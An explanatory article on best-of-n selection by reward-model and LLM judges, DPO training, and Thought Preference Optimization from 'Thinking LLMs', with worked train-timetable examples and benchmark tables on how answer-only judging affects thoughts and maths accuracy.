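# Best-of-n selection of thoughts and answers by a judge: procedure, cost and selection bias

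## Thoughts, answers, judges and best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model by sampling more than once. The model writes n outputs for the same prompt, a second model scores them, and only the output with the highest score is kept. A company can show that output to a user. It can also train the model on it, so that later outputs resemble it, and repeat the cycle with the retrained model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes the procedure as one of the most widely used ways to apply extra computation when a model is used, and notes that developers of the most capable models also rely on algorithms of this family in training.

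Suppose a user writes, "My train leaves at 9:40 and the walk to the station takes 25 minutes. When should I leave?" A model that responds to this prompt four times will probably give at least two different answers.

### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding program then picks one token and appends it to the text. If the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the same prompt gives the same output as long as the hardware and software stay the same. More often, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

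Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates this effect for a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below adds the chance that four separate draws all pick the leading token, which is that token's probability raised to the fourth power.

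| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | All four draws agree on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 57% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 4% |

The model chooses each token based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so a single different draw near the start can change the rest of the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 possible continuations that are twenty tokens long.

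Best-of-n needs this variety because under greedy decoding the n outputs would be identical, and the scoring model would have nothing to choose between. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range of temperatures when the outputs will become training data. Developers often combine the temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. At temperature 1 and p = 0.95, the toy system above could no longer deny the request.

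### Candidates, thoughts and answers

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the thought, before their answer. The user receives the answer but usually does not see the thought. For example, when the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was asked for a short poem about a goldfish, it wrote several paragraphs of notes on imagery, movement and rhyme, which Lambert reprints, before writing the poem. The notes are the thought and the poem is the answer. Together, a thought and its answer form a candidate, which is one sampled output for a prompt.

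Four candidates for the train question might look like this. The scores come from the first row of a worked example in Lambert's book, and the texts are invented to go with them.

| Candidate | Thought | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:40 minus 25 minutes is 9:15. Better to leave some slack. | Leave at 9:05, so that you have ten minutes to spare. | 0.7 |
| B | 25 minutes before 9:40 is 9:25. | Leave at 9:25. | 0.3 |
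| C | 9:40 minus 25 minutes is 9:15. | Leave at 9:15. | 0.5 |
| D | Walking speeds vary. | That depends on how fast you walk. | 0.2 |

Best-of-n with n = 4 keeps candidate A. In general, given a prompt $x$, candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a score $s$, it returns the $y_j$ with the largest $s(x, y_j)$.

### Judges

The scores come from a judge, a model that scores or compares candidates. There are two common kinds. A reward model is a language model with a small added output layer, so that it returns one number for a prompt and an output. It usually learns from pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. This training standardly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer output 1 to output 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference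 between scores matters. If the scores in the table came from such a reward model, they would imply that a person prefers A to D about 62% of the time, and adding 10 to all four scores would leave the preference probabilities unchanged.

The other kind of judge is a general language model with written instructions for grading. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge must briefly compare two outputs and then give a verdict of A, B or tie, ignoring the order of the outputs, their length and the names of the assistants. Such warnings are meant to counter judge bias, a systematic preference for some feature other than quality. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes how a developer can instead use the probabilities that the judge gives to the tokens "A" and "B" as a graded preference. Prompted judges are convenient because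 they need no training data of their own, but Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

Judging is pointwise when the judge scores each candidate alone, and pairwise when it picks the better of two. A reward model judges pointwise even though it is trained on pairs. For the four candidates in the train question, pointwise judging takes four evaluations, while pairwise judging takes six comparisons, or twelve if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Pairwise judging also requires a way to turn the wins and losses into a ranking.

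A candidate's true quality is what the score is supposed to measure, such as correctness or real usefulness. In the table, the scores of B and D may not match their true quality. B scores higher than D, but a traveller who believes B will miss the train, while D is merely unhelpful. The judge may have scored B higher because it replies directly. Such an error does no harm if the only aim is to find the winner, but it matters if the loser is used too.

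### Selecting for a user and selecting for training

Using best-of-n to choose an answer for a user does not change the model. The company pays to generate n new candidates for each prompt, and the user sees one of them. Lambert connects related techniques with the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where customers pay for more computation per query.

When best-of-n selection is used in training, the model is fine-tuned on the selected output. An early large-scale example is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Meta's researchers sampled several outputs per prompt from their largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, scored them with their best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. They trained the smaller chat models on the large model's selected outputs. This method is usually called rejection sampling. Lambert says it is widely used and poorly documented, and puts the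 typical number of candidates at 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

*Llama 2* treats the gap between the highest and the median score as the potential gain from such training. For the train question, the median is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.7, so the gap is 0.3. True quality may not rise with the score. An inexpensive control, included in the exercises in Lambert's book, is to train a second copy of the model on candidates picked at random from the same pool. If the copy trained on winners does no better, either the judge or the pool gave no useful signal.

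The main subject here is selection for training, repeated over several rounds. A round is one cycle of sampling, judging, selecting and training. Experiments on selection at the moment of use are also relevant, because both procedures take the maximum of the same kind of score, and selection at use lets researchers observe the effect of that maximum separately from the effects of training. These experiments can't show what a model learns from the selected outputs.

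### Learning from a winner and a loser

Fine-tuning on winners makes the winning text more probable but does not directly act on the other candidates. Preference optimization also uses a loser. It trains on preference pairs, each made up of a chosen and a rejected candidate for the same prompt. If the pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates, A is chosen and D is rejected, and training shifts probability from texts like D towards texts like A.

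The most common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. The older approach first fitted a reward model to people's preferences, and then trained the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible solution to that problem has a known form. In it, the reward of an output equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model looks only at differences between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, with no separate reward model in it:

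$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)\big]$$

$$\Delta_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x), \qquad \Delta_r = \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen candidate and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ measure how far training has moved the log-probability of the chosen and rejected candidates, respectively. $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$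 is a positive number; a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

At the first step the two models are identical, so $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are both zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A by 1 and lowers that of D by 2, the input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.554. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of A fell by 1 and that of D fell by 4, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Lambert reports that in practice the probabilities of both texts often fall, with that of the rejected text falling faster. The loss also doesn't depend on the size of the judge's scores, so a pair scored 0.7 and 0.2 is treated the same as a pair scored 0.70 and 0.69.

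### From answer keys to judges

The first methods that trained models on their own selected reasoning used questions with known answers instead of a judge. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few examples of worked reasoning and had it write a rationale and a final answer for each question in a training set. It kept the rationales whose final answer matched the known one, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model until progress stopped. For questions the model got wrong, *STaR* supplied the right answer as a hint, had the model reason towards it, and left the hint out of the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model answered 72.5% of questions correctly, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

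STaR took a single greedy output per question, so its filter accepted or rejected outputs but did not rank them. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assumed that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that don't. This is reasonable on average, but with five options per question, a worthless rationale attached to a random guess still passes the filter one time in five.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the two missing steps, sampling many candidates per prompt and training on the losers as well as the winners. In each round they sampled 30 candidates for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and paired candidates that had the right final number with candidates that had a wrong one. They trained on these pairs with DPO plus a second term that directly raises the probability of the chosen candidate.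 The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on separate test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three rounds.

In their comparisons, fine-tuning on the winners alone, as in the first round of STaR, reached 65.2%. DPO without the second term reached 61.8%, and the probability of the chosen candidates fell during training, which is the weakness of the loss described above. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%, so fresh candidates from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

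For problems with checkable answers, developers have since moved mostly to large-scale reinforcement learning on correctness, the method behind OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. But most of what people ask a model has no answer key, and a key works poorly even for the train question. If the key is "9:15", exact matching keeps only C and rejects A, B and D, although A is arguably more useful than C.

When there is no answer key, a judge can score the answers instead. Earlier work such as *Llama 2* had already selected answers by a judge's score. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) applied this selection to candidates that contain a thought, using a judge that sees only the answers, and called the method Thought Preference Optimization. On the train question, such a judge can rank A first, as the scores in the table do. It can also be wrong about A, and there is no key to check its judgment against.

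## One round of sampling, judging and training

Thought Preference Optimization trains a model that normally answers straight away to write a thought first. Researchers at Meta and two American universities published the method in October 2024 in *Thinking LLMs*. They had no collection of good thoughts to train on, and no judge that could grade thoughts. Instead, they prompted the model for thoughts, had a judge grade only the answers, and trained on the whole candidates. Their main experiment ran roughly like this:

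```text
model = Llama-3-8B-Instruct

repeat for up to 4 rounds:
    pairs = empty list
    for each of 5,000 prompts not used before:
        sample 8 candidates from model, given thought instructions + prompt
            (temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95)
        split each candidate into thought and answer
        for each candidate that splits correctly:
            score = judge(prompt, answer)      # the judge does not see the thought
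            subtract a penalty from the score if the answer is long
        chosen   = candidate with the highest score
        rejected = candidate with the lowest score, or a malformed one
        add (instructions + prompt, chosen, rejected) to pairs

# both with thought and answer
    model = model after DPO training on pairs
```

For the train question, the chosen half of the preference pair contains A's thought about leaving some slack along with the advice to leave at 9:05, and the rejected half contains D's remark about walking speeds along with its non-answer. DPO works with the log-probability of a whole candidate. For a thought $z$ followed by an answer $y$, this is a sum:

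$$\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Training on the pair can therefore make A's thought more probable, even though the judge never read it.

The researchers hid the thoughts from the judge for practical reasons. People rarely write their thoughts down, so there is little data for training a judge of thoughts, and human thoughts might not be the kind that helps a language model. The researchers also preferred to optimize the answer directly because the user receives only the answer.

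### Prompting for a thought

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In the first round, it writes a separate thought only because it is prompted to. The researchers compared two prompts. The generic thought prompt leaves the content of the thought open, while the specific thought prompt requires a draft answer and an evaluation of that draft. Both require a fixed phrase or tag at the start of the final answer, so a simple text search can separate it from the thought. The specific prompt gives developers more control, but they have to know in advance what kind of thought is useful.

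In one published example for the specific prompt, the trained model is asked which dog breed is smallest. In its thought, it drafts an answer that names the Chihuahua and gives its height as 15–23 cm, then evaluates the draft and suggests adding "some interesting facts or tidbits". The final answer is livelier and repeats the range, but it then presents a height of 25 cm as exceptionally small, which contradicts that range. A judge that reads only the answer could notice the contradiction but couldn't detect that the draft didn't contain it.

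### Scoring the answers

The researchers tried two judges. The default was ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combine them into a weighted average. A small network sets the weights according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the developers subtracted from each one just enough of the verbosity rating to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, scored 84.2.

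The other judge, the Self-Taught Evaluator, reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 without any human preference labels. For each user instruction, a model wrote a normal answer and a good answer to a related but different instruction. The second answer doesn't address the original instruction, so they treated the first as the winner. They sampled 15 judgments of each pair, kept one that named the right winner, and fine-tuned the judge on it, much as STaR kept rationales that led to the right answer. Over five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3.

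A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings. The final judge picked the better answer 71.0% of the time, averaged over the two orders. It was right in both orders for only 60.6% of the pairs, so for roughly a fifth it was right in one order and wrong in the other. In Thought Preference Optimization, the judge compares every pair twice, with the positions swapped. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, so one prompt takes 56 comparisons, whereas ArmoRM needs eight evaluations.

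The wins then have to become scores. The researchers used a method that takes its name from the Elo ratings of chess players, and that much of the same team had already used in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Let $B_{mn}$ be the number of times, over both orders, that the judge preferred answer $m$ to answer $n$. The scores $s$ are the numbers that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(s_m - s_n)$$

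The pairwise method fits the Bradley–Terry model to the judge's verdicts. Suppose that, for the train question, the judge prefers A to B, A to D and C to B in both orders, but picks whichever answer comes first when it compares A with C, C with D, or B with D. Then A has five wins, C four, D two and B one. The fitted scores are about 1.4 for A, 0.7 for C, −0.7 for D and −1.4 for B. This judge would reject B, the answer that makes the traveller miss the train, whereas the pointwise scores led to D being rejected.

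If every pair has the same number of decided comparisons, the fitted scores rank the candidates in the same order as a count of wins. The sizes of the scores matter only because the procedure subtracts the length penalty before picking a winner and a loser. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also corrected for position by giving less weight to wins in whichever position won more often. *Thinking LLMs* added up the results from the two orders, which is enough to neutralize a judge that always picks the first answer, since both answers then get one win.

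### Building pairs and starting the next round

Some candidates lack the phrase or tag that marks the start of the answer. The researchers added these malformed candidates to the training data as rejected examples, so that DPO would teach the model to keep to the format. Without such safeguards, the rate of format errors fluctuated during training and was sometimes hard to control. Malformed candidates usually made up no more than 10% of the rejected examples, but the specific thought prompt caused more format problems. During evaluation, the researchers found that sampling again helped when an output could not be split into thought and answer. Because a malformed candidate may contain a good answer, a pair that rejects one teaches the model about format but little about quality.

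In each round, the current model trains for ten passes over the new pairs, and the researchers keep the version that does best on 1,500 validation prompts. They then discard the pairs and start the next round with new prompts and new candidates from the updated model, because they assume the older data are of lower quality. Pang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, in which fresh candidates had an advantage, give this assumption some support. Their extra loss term, however, brought no noticeable benefit here. After one round, the win rate on AlpacaEval, one of the two main benchmarks, was 31.6% with the term and 32.0% without it.

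### Four rounds with and without thoughts

To isolate the effect of the thoughts, the researchers trained a baseline with the same starting model, judge, prompts and loss, but no instructions to think. The baseline could still reason inside its answer, as chat models often do for maths problems.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a judge compares the model's answer to each with GPT-4 Turbo's. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates below are length-controlled, meaning that a statistical correction removes the estimated effect of answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts from real users, and the opponent is an older version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge in both benchmarks. The table gives win rates in per cent for models trained with ArmoRM on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset that contains human-written instructions.

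| Benchmark | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Baseline without thoughts | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | Generic thought prompt | 17.3 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Specific thought prompt | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Baseline without thoughts | 20.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
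| Arena-Hard | Generic thought prompt | 14.1 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Specific thought prompt | 12.4 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 37.3 |

Thinking lowered performance at first, which the researchers attribute to the starting model's earlier training, which had heavily optimized it for direct answers. After one round, the thinking models still trailed the baseline. On AlpacaEval, both overtook it in the second round. On Arena-Hard, the model with the specific prompt matched the baseline in the second round and took a clear lead only in the fourth, while the model with the generic prompt never caught up.

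The model trained with thoughts scored 52.5% on AlpacaEval and 37.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.4% and 33.0% for the baseline trained without them. On AlpacaEval, selection and training without thoughts added 23.5 points to the starting model's score, and thoughts added another 4.1. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the thoughts did. In an earlier set of runs on synthetic prompts, the baseline reached 42.6% after four rounds with the Self-Taught Evaluator and 48.1% with ArmoRM.

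These headline figures compare each model's best round. On AlpacaEval, that means comparing the thinking model's third round with the baseline's fourth, which widens the gap. After four rounds each, it was only 2.4 points. On Arena-Hard, comparing best rounds narrows the gap, which was 5.1 points after four rounds. The highest of several noisy scores is often partly due to luck, and the thinking model had more chances to get a lucky score because the researchers tried two thought prompts.

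The next table compares all models after the fourth round, which avoids this problem. It gives the thinking model's win rate minus the matching baseline's, in percentage points.

| Judge used in training | Training prompts | Thought prompt | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Synthetic | Generic | +4.2 | −8.9 |
| ArmoRM | Synthetic | Generic | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Generic | +1.8 | −0.4 |
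| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Specific | +2.4 | +5.1 |

On AlpacaEval, the thinking model finished ahead in all four cases. On Arena-Hard, it did so only with the specific prompt, the case the paper presents as its main result. Results on the two benchmarks differ most for the model trained with the Self-Taught Evaluator. Between the second and fourth rounds, its win rate rose from 40.2% to 46.8% on AlpacaEval but fell from 30.6% to 24.3% on Arena-Hard.

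### How much a four-point lead means

Some of a four-point lead could be chance, though noise in the judge's verdicts probably accounts for only a small part of it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged the same answers to a newer version of Arena-Hard three times under identical settings. The total score changed by only about one point, although on average 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between runs.

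The small number of prompts matters more. If every prompt counts as a win or loss, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. The standard error of the difference between two models could be as high as 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.0 on Arena-Hard. The real figures are probably lower, because both models answer the same prompts and an unusually easy or hard set affects them both. Ayyagari allowed for this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which ranked ten more recent models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Even so, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking on AlpacaEval and six of the nine on Arena-Hard were too close to tell apart, mainly because of the limited number of prompts.

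By this standard, neither headline result is secure on its own. Together, the four positive gaps on AlpacaEval are better evidence, although they all come from the same test prompts and two share a baseline.

It is also unclear what the win rates measure, because language models both selected the training data and judged the benchmark answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained ArmoRM partly on UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4 had rated. Selection by ArmoRM may therefore favour the kind of answer that GPT-4 rates highly, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge on both benchmarks. The baseline had the same advantage, so this overlap doesn't by itself explain the thinking model's lead. It could do so if writing a draft and evaluating it helps a model produce answers closer to the kind GPT-4 rates highly.

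The runs with the Self-Taught Evaluator are a partial control because that judge learned from synthetic pairs, not from GPT-4's ratings. In those runs, the thinking model kept its lead on AlpacaEval but did much worse than the baseline on Arena-Hard.

The AlpacaEval results also may not carry over to other benchmarks. The best thinking model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 18 points higher than Llama-3-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval but 9 points lower on Arena-Hard.

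Answer length is unlikely to explain the lead. After one round, the thinking models' answers averaged about 1,600 characters with the generic prompt and 1,400 with the specific one, while the baseline's averaged 2,800. The researchers report that answers did not grow much during training.

Later work has found similar gains with other training methods. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) uses online reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores only the answer. It reports gains of 3 to 7 points over matched models without thoughts, again on chat benchmarks with a language model as judge. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds a checklist-based reward for the thinking itself.

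### Grade-school maths with an answer key

The researchers also compared the thinking model with the baseline by category, using new UltraFeedback prompts, 200 in each of 20 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. The thinking model did well in fields such as marketing, health and translation, where one might not expect reasoning to help. The ranking of the categories varied a lot with the judge and the thought prompt, so the researchers drew no conclusion about which category benefits most, but they named maths as one of the few that improved consistently.

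For maths, this can be checked without a judge, because GSM8K, the set of word problems that Pang and colleagues used for training, has answer keys. *Thinking LLMs* used it as a held-out check, a measure of true quality that plays no part in selection or training. The starting model reasons step by step in its answers even without a thought prompt, so the paper also tested a version of each problem that told the model to output only the number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

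| Model | Training prompts | Original problem | "Only the number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no thought prompt | none | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Baseline after four rounds | Synthetic | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| Starting model with thought prompt | none | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| Generic thought prompt after four rounds | Synthetic | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| Generic thought prompt after four rounds | UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 10.2 |
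| Specific thought prompt after four rounds | UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 43.4 |

On the original problems, training with the generic prompt changed accuracy little, while the model with the specific prompt scored well below the others. When the models had to give only the number, accuracy fell in every case, most of all with the generic prompt.

This is odd because a thinking model can do its working in the thought and still give a bare number as the answer. Perhaps the thoughts, which also became shorter during training, no longer contained the working. Or perhaps the models applied the instruction to the thought as well and skipped the calculation. The accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation. The test is also imperfect because the starting model sometimes included a line of arithmetic in its output despite the instruction.

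The researchers attribute the decline to a training set-up that was not suited to maths, since only 2.2% of their training instructions were in that category. They expect that more maths prompts and a judge that can evaluate the answers would help. They also note that other teams had seen maths scores drop after general instruction training. The baseline fits this explanation, because it lost 18 points on the number-only problems without any thought prompt. But the explanation doesn't account for the much larger losses of the models with the generic prompt, one of which trained on the same synthetic prompts as the baseline.

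In the comparison by category, GPT-4 preferred the specific-prompt model's answers to the baseline's on maths prompts, but on the original GSM8K problems, the same kind of model was 7 points less accurate than the baseline in the table. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two tests used different problems and the baseline in the table had trained on synthetic prompts. Still, a judge's preference for an answer to a maths problem is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

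Thinking may also do harm outside maths. Li et al. (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that explicit reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, often because it draws attention away from the parts of the prompt relevant to the instruction. They recovered much of the lost performance with a classifier that decided when the model should reason. *Thinking LLMs* had already suggested that direct answers might work better in some situations, and that a model could learn to switch between several kinds of thought, but the researchers had not tried this.

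## What selection by answer does to the thoughts

In Thought Preference Optimization, a thought enters the chosen half of a preference pair because the answer that followed it scored highest. Whether the thought helped produce that answer has no direct effect on the selection.

### Equal credit for unequal thoughts

Suppose the model writes candidate A again for the train question, along with two new candidates, E and F, that end in the same answer.

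| Candidate | Thought | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:40 minus 25 minutes is 9:15. Better to leave some slack. | Leave at 9:05, so that you have ten minutes to spare. | 0.7 |
| E | Morning trains can be crowded. | Leave at 9:05, so that you have ten minutes to spare. | 0.7 |
| F | 25 minutes before 9:40 is 9:25. Ten minutes of slack makes it 9:05. | Leave at 9:05, so that you have ten minutes to spare. | 0.7 |

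A's thought is useful, while E's is irrelevant. E can still end in a good answer because a language model can often do an easy subtraction without writing it down. F's thought contains two mistakes that cancel out. The first step gives 9:25, which is ten minutes too late, and the second subtracts twenty minutes instead of ten. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer has the same input in all three cases, so it returns the same score.

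DPO treats the three thoughts alike too. Suppose a developer pairs each candidate with D, which says that the departure time depends on how fast you walk. In the notation of the DPO loss, training pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen candidate with the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)$$

and pushes down every token in the rejected candidate with the same weight. At the first step this is β/2, or 0.05 if β is 0.1. The weight shrinks as the model learns the pair, but at any moment it is the same for the tokens of the thought as for those of the answer. This weight is the credit that a thought receives.

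The same rule can penalize good reasoning. In an example from *Thinking LLMs*, the starting model converts the hexadecimal number A4F1 to decimal. In its thought, it converts every digit correctly but makes an error in the final addition and gets 42,125 instead of 42,225. Without a thought, the model answers 2,625. Both answers are wrong when graded against an answer key. If the response with the thought became the rejected half of a pair, training would make its correct steps less probable along with the error.

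It is sometimes hard to judge how much credit a thought deserves. One trained model was asked for the profit on 40 canvas bags bought for $4 each and sold for $8 each. The draft in its thought treated $4 as the price of a pack of five and got $288. The model then called the calculation correct but doubted the result because the profit seemed absurdly large, which is a poor reason. Its final answer gave the correct profit, $160. Selection by answer would reward the wrong draft, the poor reason and the decision to recalculate equally.

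### What averaging can separate

We can't tell A from E or F by looking at a single pair, but a round contains thousands of pairs. If useful thoughts lead to good answers more often than other thoughts do, they are more common among the winners. The first two columns of figures in this table are invented, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Kind of thought | Share of all candidates | How often the answer is good | Share of good answers | Share of bad answers |
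|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 80% | 68% | 24% |
| Irrelevant | 30% | 50% | 25% | 37% |
| Faulty | 20% | 20% | 7% | 39% |

If every pair combines a random good answer with a random bad one, useful thoughts are on the chosen side almost three times as often as on the rejected side, and faulty thoughts are on the rejected side almost six times as often as on the chosen side. Over many pairs, training therefore favours useful thoughts, although about a third of the chosen thoughts are still irrelevant or faulty. Training also reinforces habits that merely accompany useful thoughts, such as a stock opening phrase.

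Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a result of this kind for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of candidates for each prompt and, in their setting, gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A candidate's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let $p$ be the share of candidates whose thought is accurate and complete, $a$ the rate of right answers after such thoughts, $b$ the rate after all other thoughts, and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the expected credit is

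$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{s}\ \text{ for a sound thought,} \qquad -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{s}\ \text{ for any other.}$$

In the invented example, $p$ is 0.5, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.38, so a sound thought receives an average credit of +0.43 and any other thought receives −0.43. The proof assumes that $a$ is greater than $b$, which Wen and colleagues justify by the large amount of coherent text in models' pretraining data. If a model can answer a question equally well without sound reasoning, $a$ equals $b$ and the average credit is zero for both kinds of thought. If a judge replaces the answer key, $a$ and $b$ become the rates at which the judge scores answers highly, so thoughts that lead to convincing wrong answers can also gain credit.

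Wen and colleagues also tested the idea on a 32-billion-parameter model, before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 1,024 candidates per maths problem and had a smaller reasoning model check the thoughts. When they counted a problem as solved only if at least one candidate had both a correct thought and a correct answer, the trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of samples. When they counted answers alone, the original model caught up at large numbers of samples, which they attribute to faulty reasoning that reached correct answers by luck. The finding depends on the model that checked the thoughts, although they confirmed by hand that it was reliable.

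### Shorter thoughts over four rounds

In Thought Preference Optimization, the thoughts changed most visibly in length. The table gives the average number of characters on validation prompts for the models trained with ArmoRM on UltraFeedback.

| Thought prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 815 | 605 | 467 | 346 | 314 |
| Specific | 2,125 | 1,560 | 1,430 | 1,320 | 1,494 |

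After four rounds, thoughts were 61% shorter with the generic prompt and 30% shorter with the specific one, which asks for a draft and an evaluation. With the specific prompt, thoughts got longer again in the last round. The researchers noticed that the model trained with this prompt had learned to draft and evaluate several times without being told to, which may explain the increase.

The length penalty counted only the answer, so the procedure didn't directly reward short thoughts. The penalty could still have shortened them indirectly, since a candidate with a short answer probably has a short draft in its thoughts. Rejecting malformed candidates could also have shortened the thoughts, because some long thoughts never reached an answer. But both effects should be stronger with the specific prompt, and the thoughts it produced shrank less. Perhaps candidates with shorter thoughts won more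 often. *Thinking LLMs* doesn't compare the thought lengths of winners and losers, so the cause is unknown.

Benchmark win rates rose while the thoughts shrank, so much of the lost text was probably unnecessary for those prompts. When asked which soil suits a cactus, a model trained with the generic prompt wrote a thought with three short points: consider what cacti need, remember that they come from dry regions, and consider the pH. The model expanded these into a full guide in its answer. It recommended "neutral to slightly alkaline" soil, then wrote in the next sentence that most cacti prefer slightly acidic to neutral soil. The thought had mentioned pH without specifying a range.

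Shorter thoughts may have hurt performance on maths. Maths had some of the shortest thoughts, along with conversation, language and general knowledge, while research, art and writing had longer ones. This fits the suspicion that the models with the generic prompt did so badly on number-only problems because their thoughts no longer contained the working.

### Whether the thoughts still explain the answers

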